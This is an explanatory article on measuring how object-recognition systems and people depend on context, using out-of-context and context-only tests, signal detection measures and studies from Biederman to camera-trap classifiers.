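# Testing object recognition with objects out of context and with context alone

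## The two tests and what counts as an error

Object recognition, in computer vision, is the task of naming or locating the things in an image. Systems learn it from large collections of photographs, where objects usually appear in typical surroundings, such as cows on grass, boats on water, and fire hydrants beside streets. A system can therefore reach a correct answer from the object's appearance or from its surroundings. An ordinary test set does not show which of these the system used, because its photographs follow the same patterns as the training photographs. Researchers use two tests to tell them apart. The out-of-context test shows an object in surroundings where it rarely occurs and counts how often the system fails to report it. The context-only test shows the usual surroundings without the object and counts how often the system reports it anyway.

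### Four kinds of image

The target object is the one whose presence or identity the system has to report. Everything else in the image is context: the background, the type of scene and the other objects. If the target is a fire hydrant and the two settings are a street and a warehouse, there are four kinds of image.

| | Street | Warehouse | What the test compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrant present | Hydrant in its usual place | Hydrant out of place | Out-of-context test: are there more misses in the warehouse? |
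| Hydrant absent | Street alone | Warehouse alone | Context-only test: are there more false positives in the street? |

A miss occurs when the hydrant is there and the system does not report it or names something else. A false positive occurs when the system reports a hydrant that is absent. Researchers who study vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, call this object hallucination. The street is a spurious cue, a feature of the context that predicts the object in training data but is not part of the object. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) formalises the four cells in terms of spurious cues.

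Each test needs the results in both cells of its row. A system that misses a fifth of the hydrants in warehouses may also miss a fifth of them in streets because the hydrants are small or dark. In that case, the warehouse setting isn't causing the errors.

One row without the other can also mislead. A system that answers "no" to every question makes no false positives, so it passes the context-only test perfectly while recognising nothing. In *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" throughout, so it scored 100% on the questions about absent objects and 0% on those about present ones. A system that always answers "yes" gets the opposite scores. Neither system's answers differ between street and warehouse, so a study that reports only differences would pass them both. *HallusionBench* (2023), a set of trick questions about images, therefore starts by comparing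 the number of "yes" answers with the number of questions for which "yes" is right, since further analysis has little point if a model strongly favours one answer whatever the question.

### Hit rate, false-positive rate, sensitivity and criterion

The hit rate H is the share of images containing the object in which the system reports it, and the miss rate is 1 − H. The false-positive rate F is the share of images without the object in which the system reports it.

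Signal detection theory turns these two rates into two other numbers. As Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, set it out, an observer receives some amount of evidence on each trial and says "present" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence tends to be higher when the object is there, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint:

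d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The criterion c is negative when an observer tends to say "present" and positive when the observer is reluctant to say it. With equal numbers of present and absent images and a neutral criterion (c = 0), a d′ of 1 corresponds to 69% correct and a d′ of 2 to 84%.

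An invented example shows what the conversion is good for. Two systems look at 100 images of each of the four kinds.

| | Street: hits / false positives | Warehouse: hits / false positives | d′, street to warehouse | c, street to warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 / 26 | 74 / 5 | 2.29 to 2.29 | −0.50 to +0.50 |
| System B | 95 / 26 | 74 / 26 | 2.29 to 1.29 | −0.50 to 0.00 |

In the out-of-context test, both systems miss 21 more hydrants in the warehouse than in the street. The results for images without hydrants show how the systems differ. System A distinguishes hydrants from other things equally well in both places but is more likely to label a street image "hydrant", whether or not it contains one, while System B is worse at telling them apart in the warehouse. Accuracy alone would hide the change in System A's behaviour, since it gets 169 of 200 images right in each setting.

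The same confusion occurs in real data. Dong and colleagues compared how well two language models decide whether to call a software tool. Their accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, yet one model rarely called the tool and the other called it in most cases. *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* recounts how critics faulted early experiments on scene context in people for ignoring response bias.

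Readers can sometimes calculate d′ and c from published counts. *CAST* (2026), which proposes a way of steering a vision-language model's attention with captions, gives the counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,000 yes/no questions about objects in photographs. Without the steering, the model said "yes" to 1,360 of 1,500 present objects and 274 of 1,500 absent ones, giving a d′ of 2.23 and a c of −0.21. With it, false positives fell to 120 but misses rose from 140 to 223, giving a d′ of 2.45 and a c of +0.18. Discrimination improved a little, but the shift in criterion alone would have reduced the false positives to about 147, so most of the reduction came from a stricter criterion for saying "yes".

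If a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses the standard remedy of calculating the rate for x answers out of n as (x + 0.5)/(n + 1) instead of x/n. Calculating d′ requires both H and F, so a study that reports only misses or only false positives does not give enough information.

### Three answer formats

What counts as a miss or a false positive depends on the answers a system can give. An image classifier must give every image a label from a fixed list, so when it misses an object, it always names something else. It might label the hydrant in the warehouse "forklift", for example, which is not much of a mistake if the picture also contains a forklift. Empty scenes are also a problem. If the list contains neither "street" nor "none of these", "fire hydrant" may be the least bad label for an empty street. Choosing it is therefore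 weaker evidence of an error than answering "yes" when asked directly whether the image contains a hydrant.

An object detector draws boxes around objects, labels them and gives each box a confidence score. Researchers keep only the boxes above some cut-off, so the output may contain no box at all for a missed hydrant. The cut-off acts as a criterion, but the same cut-off can produce different criteria in different detectors. Li and colleagues tested two open-vocabulary detectors, which accept any object name as a query, and counted a detection with a confidence of at least 0.25 as "yes". The "yes" rate for Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro was 91.7% for present objects and 44.9% for absent ones, compared with 63.1% and 18.6% for OWLv2. These rates give a c of −0.63 for Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro and +0.28 for OWLv2.

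A yes/no question gives hits and false positives directly. The usual form, "Is there a … in the image?", comes from POPE, the benchmark that *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced. Rewording the question four ways moved the score there by only two points, from 66.7 to 68.7. Other influences are harder to dismiss:

- A model may prefer one answer word. Dong and colleagues also put their questions in reversed form, so that "no" became the answer in favour of acting. In four of the 16 models they tested, what had looked like caution was mostly a preference for the word "no".
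- The evaluator has to extract the answer somehow. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes four ways of doing so, among them a search of the generated text for "yes" or "no".

### Why using context is not in itself a mistake

In a blurred photograph, the same dark blob can look like a plate on a table or a car on a road, and the surroundings are often the only clue. People rely on them too. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* reports that objects nobody could recognise in isolation become easy to recognise in a scene. *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition* presents causal evidence that expectations from the scene help the visual cortex disambiguate degraded objects.

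Probability theory gives the reason. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, describe vision as a combination of a likelihood, how probable the image is given some state of the world, with a prior, how probable that state was to begin with. For a patch of image that might be a hydrant, Bayes' rule in its odds form reads:

odds of a hydrant, given patch and setting = [P(patch | hydrant) / P(patch | no hydrant)] × odds of a hydrant, given the setting

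The ratio in brackets measures the local evidence. Leaving out the setting assumes that appearance and context are independent given whether the object is present. Under this assumption, once we know whether a hydrant is there, knowing the setting doesn't help us predict how the patch looks.

Suppose that 30% of street images contain a hydrant and 0.3% of warehouse images do. A patch that is 50 times likelier to occur if a hydrant is there turns street odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, into 21.4, which is a probability of 96%. In the warehouse the odds go from about 0.003 to 0.15, a probability of 13%. Other strengths of evidence give these results:

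| Local evidence | Probability in the street | Probability in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times likelier without a hydrant | 0.04% | 0.0003% |
| 3 times likelier with a hydrant | 56% | 1% |
| 50 times likelier with a hydrant | 96% | 13% |
| 100,000 times likelier with a hydrant | over 99.99% | 99.7% |

In Yuille and Kersten's account, an ideal observer makes decisions that minimize expected loss. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it reports a hydrant whenever the probability of one exceeds one half. It will therefore accept an ambiguous smudge in a street and reject an object that looks fairly like a hydrant in a warehouse. Both decisions will sometimes be wrong, and these are the errors that the two tests count.

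Under the standard assumption of normal distributions with equal spread, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of the odds against the object, divided by d′. With System A's d′ of 2.29 and the priors above, the ideal observer would find 78% of the hydrants in streets but only 8% of those in warehouses, with false-positive rates of 6.5% in streets and about 0.01% in warehouses. It would do far worse than System A on the out-of-context test, even though no observer with the same d′ could beat it on images in their natural proportions.

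So a gap between street and warehouse does not by itself show that a system is at fault. In the table, the setting matters greatly in the middle rows and hardly at all in the top and bottom ones. Over-reliance on context is evident when the system misses a plainly visible hydrant or reports one that is plainly absent. Li and colleagues similarly explain that models fail when the evidence from the object's own region is weak and the prior from the scene takes over. Misses on tiny, blurred or half-hidden objects are therefore weak evidence of over-reliance. The most practical way to check whether the evidence in an image was strong enough is to show people the same image.

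The calculation is idealised in several ways. Streets contain bollards and litter bins that resemble hydrants, so the same patch may be weaker evidence there than in a warehouse, and the independence assumption fails. The right answer also depends on how bad each error is. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, the ideal observer should say "hydrant" at any probability above 10%, and the 13% in the warehouse is enough. Tests also change the base rates, often by showing the object in half of the images, while the system keeps the expectations it learned in training. Those expectations are hard to inspect directly because neural networks, as Yuille and Kersten point out, often learn the final probabilities without a separate prior and likelihood. Finding out how much the setting contributes therefore takes experiments on the images.

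### Natural adversarial examples

Natural adversarial examples are photographs in which people easily recognise the object but a system does not. The term adapts "adversarial example", which originally meant an input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, typically by adding a small, computed pattern of pixel changes to a photograph. The scene stays the same, so the resulting error shows a weakness to crafted noise and has little to do with context.

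A natural adversarial example is a realistic image without any such noise. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built a test set of these images, ImageNet-A. They downloaded many photographs, deleted those that a standard classifier got right, and picked clear images by hand from the rest. They estimate that human accuracy on the set is about 90%. They note that crafted pixel patterns mostly fool models of one family, whereas their photographs also fooled model families that were not used in the selection. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) applies a similar selection method to object detectors.

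Natural adversarial examples overlap with out-of-context images but are not the same. A photograph belongs in the category because a system failed on it, whatever the cause. Hendrycks and colleagues saw classifiers make errors based on shape, such as confusing digital clocks with keyboards, and errors based on setting, such as associating snow with shovels. Because the photographs are selected for these failures, the error rate on such a set does not indicate how common the errors are in ordinary photographs.

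### Measuring how unusual a pairing is

"Rarely found there" needs a number if studies are to grade their images. The usual one is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, which compares how often two things appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] / [ −ln p(x, y) ]

NPMI runs from −1, for things that never appear together, through 0, for things that appear together as often as expected by chance, to 1, for things that appear only together. In a set of 10,000 photographs, for example, 1,000 might show streets, 1,000 warehouses and 400 hydrants. Of the hydrant photographs, 300 show streets and three show warehouses, in line with the priors used earlier. The proportion of photographs showing both a hydrant and a street is 0.03, against 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004 expected by chance, a ratio of 7.5. Their NPMI is therefore ln 7.5 /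 −ln 0.03 = 2.01 / 3.51 = 0.57. For the hydrant and the warehouse, it is −2.59 / 8.11 = −0.32.

Dividing by −ln p(x, y) makes rare and common things easier to compare. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain that this helps because people appear in photographs with almost everything and toasters with almost nothing. They score pairs of objects using human annotations of 117,266 photographs. A toaster and a microwave score high, a toaster and a car score low, and a toaster never appears with a giraffe. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) score objects against types of scene. Pizza scores +0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a zen garden.

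NPMI measures association, so a pair with a low score can still make a believable picture. The score also depends on accurate counts. Zlotnikov and colleagues obtained their counts by running an object detector over about 1.8 million photographs. If that detector tends to miss objects in unusual places, their scores will make those places look more unusual than they are. Scores computed from five other detectors correlated with theirs at 0.68 to 0.78, which shows broad agreement, but all of the detectors could share a bias.

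## Experiments with human observers

Psychologists ran both tests on people long before anyone ran them on neural networks. People rarely misname a clear object when they have unlimited time to look at it, so experimenters typically show each picture for a fifth of a second or less, which is too short for a second glance. They often follow it with a mask, a meaningless pattern that interrupts further processing. The error rates therefore measure how well people recognize objects from a single glance.

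### Objects in the wrong surroundings

In 1975 Stephen Palmer published an experiment in which people had to name a drawing of an object that appeared very briefly. They first saw a scene that the object fitted (a kitchen before a loaf of bread, for example), a scene that it did not fit, or no scene. People named the object correctly most often after a fitting scene and least often after an unfitting one. The scene also strongly affected how often they confused objects of similar shape, such as a mailbox and a loaf. Their confidence depended mostly on how closely the drawing resembled the object they named, and the scene had little influence on it.

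Palmer's results fitted a model in which each known object has a counter that gathers evidence from both the picture and the context. When a counter reaches its threshold, the person names that object. In this model, a scene that suits the object raises accuracy without making anything look clearer. This possibility became the centre of a long dispute.

In 1972, Irving Biederman disrupted the setting around objects by cutting pictures of scenes into six sections and shuffling all but the one containing the target object. Shuffling made people worse at identifying the target, even when they knew where to look and what to look for. But it also breaks up lines, surfaces and depth, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowing which objects belong where.

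In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) tested which relations between an object and its setting matter by violating them separately and in combination. They drew 42 objects on transparent sheets and laid these over 17 background drawings to make 247 scenes. Each of 96 students read the name of an object, saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, and then saw a mask with a dot marking one position. The student had to say whether the named object had been at the dot. Students missed 24.9% of the objects in normal positions and 45.0% of those that violated at least one relation.

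Some objects were smaller, better camouflaged or further from the centre of the picture than others. After correcting for these differences, Biederman and colleagues obtained the following results for single violations:

| Relation violated | Example | False positives | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hydrant on the pavement | 16% | 1.70 |
| Interposition | Building behind shows through the hydrant | 13% | 1.77 |
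| Probability | Hydrant in a kitchen | 15% | 1.42 |
| Support | Hydrant floating in the air | 16% | 1.24 |
| Position | Hydrant on top of a mailbox | 17% | 1.05 |
| Size | Hydrant larger than a building | 27% | 0.61 |

The probability violation, which corresponds to the out-of-context test, had the smallest effect of the four violations that reduced d′, although this estimate comes from only 14 scenes. Objects in the right kind of scene but the wrong position were harder to detect, and objects of the wrong size were the hardest. A study that only swaps the background may therefore fail to test much of what people know about where objects belong.

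The experiment also included what Biederman and colleagues call innocent bystanders, which are normally placed objects in a scene where another object is floating or oversized. People detected these as well as they detected objects in an undisturbed scene. The floating or oversized object had not stopped them from recognising the scene as a whole, so only that object was harder to detect.

### Seeing better or guessing better

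Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson disputed that these experiments showed an effect on perception. A participant who reads "frying pan" and then glimpses a kitchen knows that a frying pan is likely, and can guess "yes" without having made one out. After reading "fire hydrant", the same participant would do better to guess "no". This guessing raises the hit rate for objects that fit the scene and lowers it for those that don't, which is the same pattern the experimenters had attributed to perception.

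False positives showed that people tended to guess objects that suited the scene. Biederman and colleagues found that people were less likely to report an absent truck in a kitchen than an absent frying pan. The researchers had tried to rule out guessing by calculating d′, a measure of sensitivity, but they combined false positives for names that suited the scene with those for names that did not. In both the normal and the violated scenes, 30% of the trials without the named object used an improbable name. Leroy, Faure and Spotorno (2020) explain in *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects* that this pooling makes sensitivity look too high for objects that fit the scene and too low for those that do not.

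A worked example shows how large the distortion can be, using invented false-positive rates and hit rates close to those of Biederman and colleagues.

| | Hits | False positives for such names | d′ with the pooled rate (20.5%) | d′ with the separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object that fits the scene | 75% | 25% | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Object that does not fit | 55% | 10% | 0.95 | 1.41 |

People seem to see fitting objects much better when sensitivity is calculated with the pooled false-alarm rate, but the advantage disappears with separate rates. The whole difference in hits then comes from the criterion, which moves from 0.00 for fitting objects to +0.58 for unfitting ones. System A behaves the same way in the street and the warehouse.

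Hollingworth and Henderson (1998), in *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?*, reran the experiment and calculated d′ with a separate false-positive rate for each condition. The advantage for objects that fit the scene disappeared. To remove the cue that made guessing possible, they then showed the scene first and two object names afterwards, one of which named an object in the scene. Either both objects fit the scene or neither did, so a preference for plausible answers could not help observers choose. One of these experiments showed no effect of the scene, and another showed an advantage for objects that did not fit.

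A follow-up, *Object identification is isolated from scene semantic constraint*, tested whether seeing an object in a scene where it belongs helps people take in its visual details. Participants had to tell which of two examples of the same kind of object they had seen, such as which of two toasters. They did no better when the object belonged in the scene, as a toaster does in a kitchen. Hollingworth and Henderson concluded that people identify objects without using their knowledge of which scenes those objects belong in.

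The objection is strongest for the hydrant in the kitchen. It can also explain part of the drop in performance for floating or misplaced objects, because a dot in mid-air marks an unlikely place for a hydrant and makes people more likely to answer "no". The effect of wrong size is harder to explain this way, because an enormous hydrant can stand in a plausible spot. People also made both more misses and more false positives in those scenes, whereas a stricter criterion for answering "yes" would have reduced the false positives.

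Later researchers mostly answered the objection by replacing yes/no questions with naming, in which people type whatever they think they saw, as *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* recounts. Davenport and Potter used naming in 2004 with photographs of a person or object in front of a consistent or inconsistent background, such as a priest in a church or on a football field. Each picture appeared for 80 milliseconds, followed by a mask. People named objects more accurately against consistent backgrounds, and they also named backgrounds more accurately when the object was consistent. They were most accurate with objects that had no background, so even a consistent background made objects harder to name, perhaps because the viewer has to separate the object from it.

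Asking people to name an object makes lucky guesses rarer, since someone who recognises a farm could guess "pig" or "goose" as easily as "cow", but some still occur. Leroy and colleagues therefore asked people to name both the object and the scene, and excluded every trial in which one answer was right and the other was wrong but fitted with it. These made up 6.3% of trials in their first experiment and less in the other four. Averaged over objects and scenes, people were right 65% of the time when the two matched and 46% when they didn't. When the object and the scene were shown as separate pictures side by side, the figures were 65% and 52%, so a matching scene helped even when people didn't have to pick the object out of it.

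These results make it unlikely that guessing at the moment of answering explains everything. But they don't show that sensitivity improves, because naming yields no false-positive rate from which to calculate it. Leroy and colleagues favour the account that a fitting scene reduces the visual evidence a person needs before matching a shape to a remembered object. That is also a change of criterion, but it happens during recognition rather than when the person chooses an answer. This account agrees with the calculation for hydrants, in which the setting changed only the prior odds. The causal evidence on degraded objects mentioned earlier points to an effect within the visual cortex, so whether sensitivity improves remains open for images in which the object is hard to see.

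### What people report from the setting alone

People can infer a great deal about an object they can't see from its setting. In *Exploring Tiny Images*, Parikh, Zitnick and Chen asked 11 people to choose which of 21 categories a region of a photograph belonged to. They showed the region alone, the whole photograph, or the photograph with the region blanked out, which they call blind recognition. They also compared photographs at their original resolution with versions whose longer side was 32 pixels.

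| | Region alone | Surroundings alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-pixel photographs | 66% | 67% | 89% |
| Original photographs | 96% | not compared here | 98% |

In the tiny photographs, the surroundings were as informative as the object itself, and observers did much better with both. At the original resolution, they could nearly always recognize the object from its region alone, as expected from the hydrant calculation.

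The 67% figure overstates how much the setting helped. Parikh and colleagues point out that the outline of the blanked region stayed visible and sometimes revealed what the object was. They also calculated that someone who knew only a region's location and size, and always chose the most likely category, would be right about 32% of the time, compared with 5% for random choice among the 21 categories. Zhu, Xie and Yuille later showed people backgrounds from a far larger set of categories.

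Showing the "object alone" has a similar problem. Parikh and colleagues tested people on another set of small, low-resolution photographs. People named 39% of objects when the objects were cut out along their outlines and 51% when they were cut out as rectangles. The background in the corners of the rectangle helped people more than a clean outline did. Many experiments on networks use rectangular crops as their condition without context, but those crops contain some context.

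Blind recognition differs from the context-only test because the participants knew that something was behind the blank and had to name it, so a correct answer was a sound inference rather than a false positive. The closest equivalent of the context-only test in brief viewing is the comparison of absent trucks and absent frying pans, in which people made more false positives for the frying pan, which suited the kitchen.

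Brewer and Treyens (1981) found errors of the same kind in a famous experiment on memory. They had people spend a short time in a graduate student's office and later tested their memory of it. According to *Expectation-[in]congruence differentially impacts recall and recognition of object features*, people remembered typical office objects better than untypical ones, and some reported books although the room contained none. The participants were no longer looking at the office when they answered, so the error may have arisen at any point between seeing the room and remembering it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people fill in a typical scene, but weak evidence that they see things that aren't there.

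How often people add objects that were not there also depends on the task. *Drawings of real-world scenes during free recall* reports an experiment in which people drew photographs from memory after a delay. Independent judges found only 0.19 absent objects per drawing, or 1.83 per person over the whole experiment, most commonly windows. People given only the name of a type of scene, who drew what they expected to find in it, included an average of 58.4 objects that were not in the photographs. Those who drew from memory evidently relied on much more than their general idea of a beach or a kitchen.

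### Giant objects that people overlook

Eckstein and colleagues (2017), in *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, also found that people miss objects of the wrong size. Participants searched scenes for a given object, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. They often missed the target when it was much too large for the scene, even though its size made it more conspicuous and even when they looked straight at it. The object-detection networks in the study did not have this difficulty, but they were more likely than people to mistake an object with the target's shape and the wrong size for the target.

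Eckstein and colleagues regard the human misses as a side effect of a useful habit. Someone looking for a toothbrush can ignore anything the size of a broom, which speeds up the search and prevents false positives in ordinary bathrooms. If the study had included only giant targets, the networks would have looked better than people. Including wrongly sized look-alikes also revealed the disadvantage of ignoring scale, as the networks did.

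The result of comparing people with networks can also depend on whether the network is an object detector or a classifier. *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?* found that detectors performed almost perfectly however many items a display contained, because engineers build them to find every object in a scene. A classifier, which gives each image a single label, showed limits more like those of people.

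### The same pictures for people and networks

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, measured how much people and neural networks depend on context by testing both on the same altered photographs. They used 2,259 images covering 55 kinds of object and recruited 80 people online for each of ten experiments. A box showed where the object would appear, the image followed for 200 milliseconds in most experiments, and the participant typed one word. Because participants knew where to look, wrong answers could not come from searching in the wrong place.

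Context helped most when the object was small. When people saw only the rectangle around the object, their accuracy was 14% for the smallest objects (about one degree of visual angle across) and 67% for the largest (about eight degrees). A thumb held at arm's length covers roughly two degrees. Adding the rest of the photograph multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects and by 1.1 for the largest.

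The other experiments narrowed down what people take from the context:

- Blurring the surroundings slightly made no difference. Only a heavy blur, with a standard deviation of 32 pixels in an image 1,280 pixels wide, removed their benefit.
- Cutting the surroundings into four pieces and shuffling them did no harm, while shuffling 16 or 64 pieces did. The large pieces probably kept enough of the scene near the object intact.
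- A texture with the same low-level statistics as the photograph, but no recognisable content, made people slightly worse than no surroundings at all.
- Seeing the surroundings for 25 milliseconds before the object appeared was enough to help.

People therefore seem to use a rough impression of the scene and its layout, which they pick up very quickly. Matching colours and textures are not enough.

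Zhang and colleagues also pasted objects into other photographs, some with a setting that suited the object and some with one that didn't. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give the full results for people and several networks in *When Pigs Fly*. Their own network, CRTNet, processes the object and the whole image separately and combines the two. DenseNet receives only the rectangle around the object. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the smallest and largest objects.

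| Object size and observer | Object alone | Original photograph | Pasted, fitting | Pasted, unfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest: people | 10.1 | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 |
| Smallest: CRTNet | 17.4 | 50.2 | 43.9 | 10.6 |
| Smallest: DenseNet | 12.5 | 13.1 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Largest: people | 77.4 | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 |
| Largest: CRTNet | 83.0 | 92.9 | 87.7 | 66.4 |
| Largest: DenseNet | 74.9 | 74.9 | 67.2 | 63.5 |

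People recognized objects of every size less accurately in a setting that did not fit them than with no setting. Accuracy fell from 10.1% to 5.9% for the smallest objects, and from 38.9% to 22.3% and from 62.0% to 38.8% for the two intermediate sizes. CRTNet shows the same pattern.

Part of this loss comes from the pasting, which leaves unnatural edges, lighting and proportions. With the largest objects, people did worse even in a fitting setting than with the object alone. DenseNet, which takes in hardly any of the setting, lost 11 points between the object alone and the unfitting photograph. The fairer comparison is between the two pasted conditions, where people scored about 12 points lower in an unfitting setting than in a fitting one for the largest objects, and about 13 points lower for the smallest.

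In their main experiment, Bomatter and colleagues built household rooms in a 3D simulator instead of pasting objects into images. They rendered 15,773 images of 36 kinds of object, with the target always in the centre and unobstructed. An object could be in its normal place, on a plain grey or noisy background, lifted 25 centimetres into the air, in an unlikely location such as a microwave in a bathroom, or two to four times its normal size. In another condition it was both unsupported and in an unlikely place. As before, the images appeared for 200 milliseconds and people typed a word.

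Every violation lowered people's accuracy compared with the normal scene. Small objects were slightly harder to name when they floated than when they had no scene around them, and much harder when they both floated and appeared in an unlikely place. The objects were rendered as part of the scene, so crude pasting cannot explain the drop in accuracy. The wrong setting misled people when the object was too small to give them enough evidence to correct the mistake.

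The result for enlarged objects is more surprising, because making an object bigger normally makes it easier to recognise. People named enlarged objects less accurately than normal-sized ones, as expected from the experiments of Biederman and of Eckstein. CRTNet lost accuracy too. Enlarging objects did not hurt the detectors that Eckstein and colleagues tested, but that does not hold for every network, and it is least likely to hold for one built to use context.

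Across the 12 combinations of setting and object size, the correlation with human accuracy was 0.89 for CRTNet, 0.73 for the object detector Faster R-CNN, and 0.66 for DenseNet. CRTNet was less accurate than people on the simulated rooms, especially for small objects. It was trained on photographs but tested on computer-generated images, so the pattern of its accuracy across conditions is more informative than its overall accuracy.

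### What human performance can serve as a standard for

Checking whether an altered image still contains enough evidence to identify the object requires showing people that same image without a time limit. Zhang and Bomatter used unhurried viewers to decide which answers to accept, but those viewers saw the objects in their original or normal surroundings. Their answers establish what the object is, but not whether anyone could recognise it in the altered image. Studies such as STRANGE-Bench, in which people list the objects in the altered scenes, come closer to this check.

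People who see an image for 200 milliseconds provide a different standard for judging networks. Their accuracy across conditions shows how a capable visual system relies less on the object and more on the setting as the object gets smaller, and researchers can compare a network's results with that pattern. Human accuracy is not an upper limit, since CRTNet correctly named 66.4% of the largest objects in photographs where the object did not fit the setting, compared with 59.0% for people. However, CRTNet chose from a fixed list of categories with no time limit, while people saw each image once, briefly, and could answer with any word.

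The mask matters as much as the exposure time. Without one, Zhang and colleagues found little difference between exposures of 50 and 200 milliseconds, presumably because people go on processing an image after it disappears. A mask reduced the benefit of context when it appeared after 50 or 100 milliseconds, but not after 200. The timing of the mask can therefore change how much people appear to depend on context.

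People and networks find different individual images hard, and cutting people's viewing time is not enough to make their errors resemble a network's. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) examined whether longer viewing might also explain these differences, since it gives people time to reconsider, and concluded that they arise early.

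Overall scores comparing people with neural networks go out of date quickly. *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations* reported that human observers scored 93% when rapidly detecting cars and people, against 77 to 88% for AlexNet and Faster R-CNN, which were already several years old when the paper appeared in 2019. Even then, humans did not do better on every image. In *Ultra-rapid object categorization in real-world scenes with top-down manipulations*, Faster R-CNN recognised all five of the images that people most often got wrong, most of which were shown at the smallest size.

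People and networks also need to see the object at a comparable size. A network that shrinks a photograph from 1,280 pixels wide to 224 reduces an object 32 pixels wide to fewer than six. Someone looking at the original on a screen sees far more detail, so the network may miss the object for reasons unrelated to its surroundings. Zhang and Bomatter dealt with this by giving their networks an enlarged view of the object along with the full scene. For a network that receives only the shrunken photograph, the appropriate comparison is with people who see the same few pixels. In experiments of this kind by Parikh and colleagues, people given both the object and its surroundings still named 89% of the regions.

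## Unedited photographs of misplaced objects and empty scenes

In March 2018 the optics researcher Janelle Shane ran photographs of green hillsides through Microsoft Azure's image-tagging service, which returns a caption and a list of labels. The service tagged sheep in pictures that contained none. *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (Shane, 2018) shows three of these pictures and reports the same result for every landscape of that type. Shane then asked people on Twitter for photographs of sheep in strange places. The service labeled sheep indoors as cats, sheep or goats in someone's arms as dogs, sheep in water as birds or even polar bears, and goats in trees as birds or possibly giraffes.

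The empty hillsides are an informal test of context alone, and the animals in odd places are an informal test of objects out of context. The two sets of errors may come from different systems, though, because Shane mostly used another program, NeuralTalk2, for the pictures from Twitter.

### What a few chosen pictures can establish

One clear picture is enough to prove that a system can make a particular mistake. Shane's hillside photographs are also fairly strong evidence of this kind, because a tagging service can leave "sheep" out, unlike a classifier with a fixed list of labels.

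The pictures don't show how often the mistake happens. Three hillsides drawn at random would give only a loose lower limit, because a service that tags sheep in just 37% of empty hillsides would do so in all three about one time in twenty. Shane chose hers to illustrate the error, so they don't support even that limit. The pictures from Twitter are also a biased sample, because people pass on the funny mistakes and forget the correct answers.

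The pictures also lack matched controls. A sheep in someone's arms is in an unusual pose as well as an unusual place, with its legs hidden and a person filling much of the frame. In some pictures, the animal itself had been changed. Sheep painted orange were labelled as flowers, which is better evidence about the effect of colour than of setting. In the forum thread *Does anyone have a picture of sheep in a really unusual place?* (Lexica, 2018), one reader described giving the Azure service a painting of Jesus holding a lamb. The service returned the caption "a man talking on a cell phone" and the tag "cellphone" with a confidence of 0.87. The position of the arm, the style of the painting or the rarity of hand-held lambs could each have caused this error.

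*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) begins with a similar demonstration using another commercial service, ClarifAI. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the top five labels included "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, they were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A third picture, with waves and a boat, got "mammal" but not "cow". The paper shows only five labels for each picture, and the lowest for the beach had a confidence of 0.97, so the service could have been 96% confident of a cow without the label appearing. "Mammal" is also correct, though vague. These pictures are a reason to run a proper test, which Beery and colleagues went on to do.

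### Animals at familiar and new camera sites

A camera trap is a camera that biologists leave in one place to take pictures when heat or movement triggers it. The background hardly changes from one picture to the next, and no photographer chooses the framing. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 camera sites in the American Southwest and sorted the animals into 15 classes, such as coyote, bobcat and bird.

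They picked nine sites at random for testing on new locations and one for validation, which they used to decide when to stop training. The other ten were the familiar sites. There, they trained on pictures taken on even days, apart from a small share kept for validation, and tested on pictures taken on odd days. This gave 13,553 training images, 15,827 test images from familiar sites and 23,275 from new ones. Alternating the days kept the seasons the same in training and testing. The classifier was Inception-v3, a standard network of the time.

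| What the classifier received | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites | Difference in points | Increase in the odds of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images, including empty frames | 20.8% | 41.1% | 20.3 | 2.7 times |
| Whole images with animals only | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 | 3.0 times |
| The rectangle around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 | 2.7 times |

Error roughly doubled at new sites. Cropping the photographs to the animal halved the difference in percentage points, but this doesn't show that the background caused half of the problem, because cropping reduced errors at the familiar sites by just as large a factor. The crops made animals easier to name everywhere, and most of the relative increase in error at new sites remained. The odds of an error were still 2.7 times as high at a new site.

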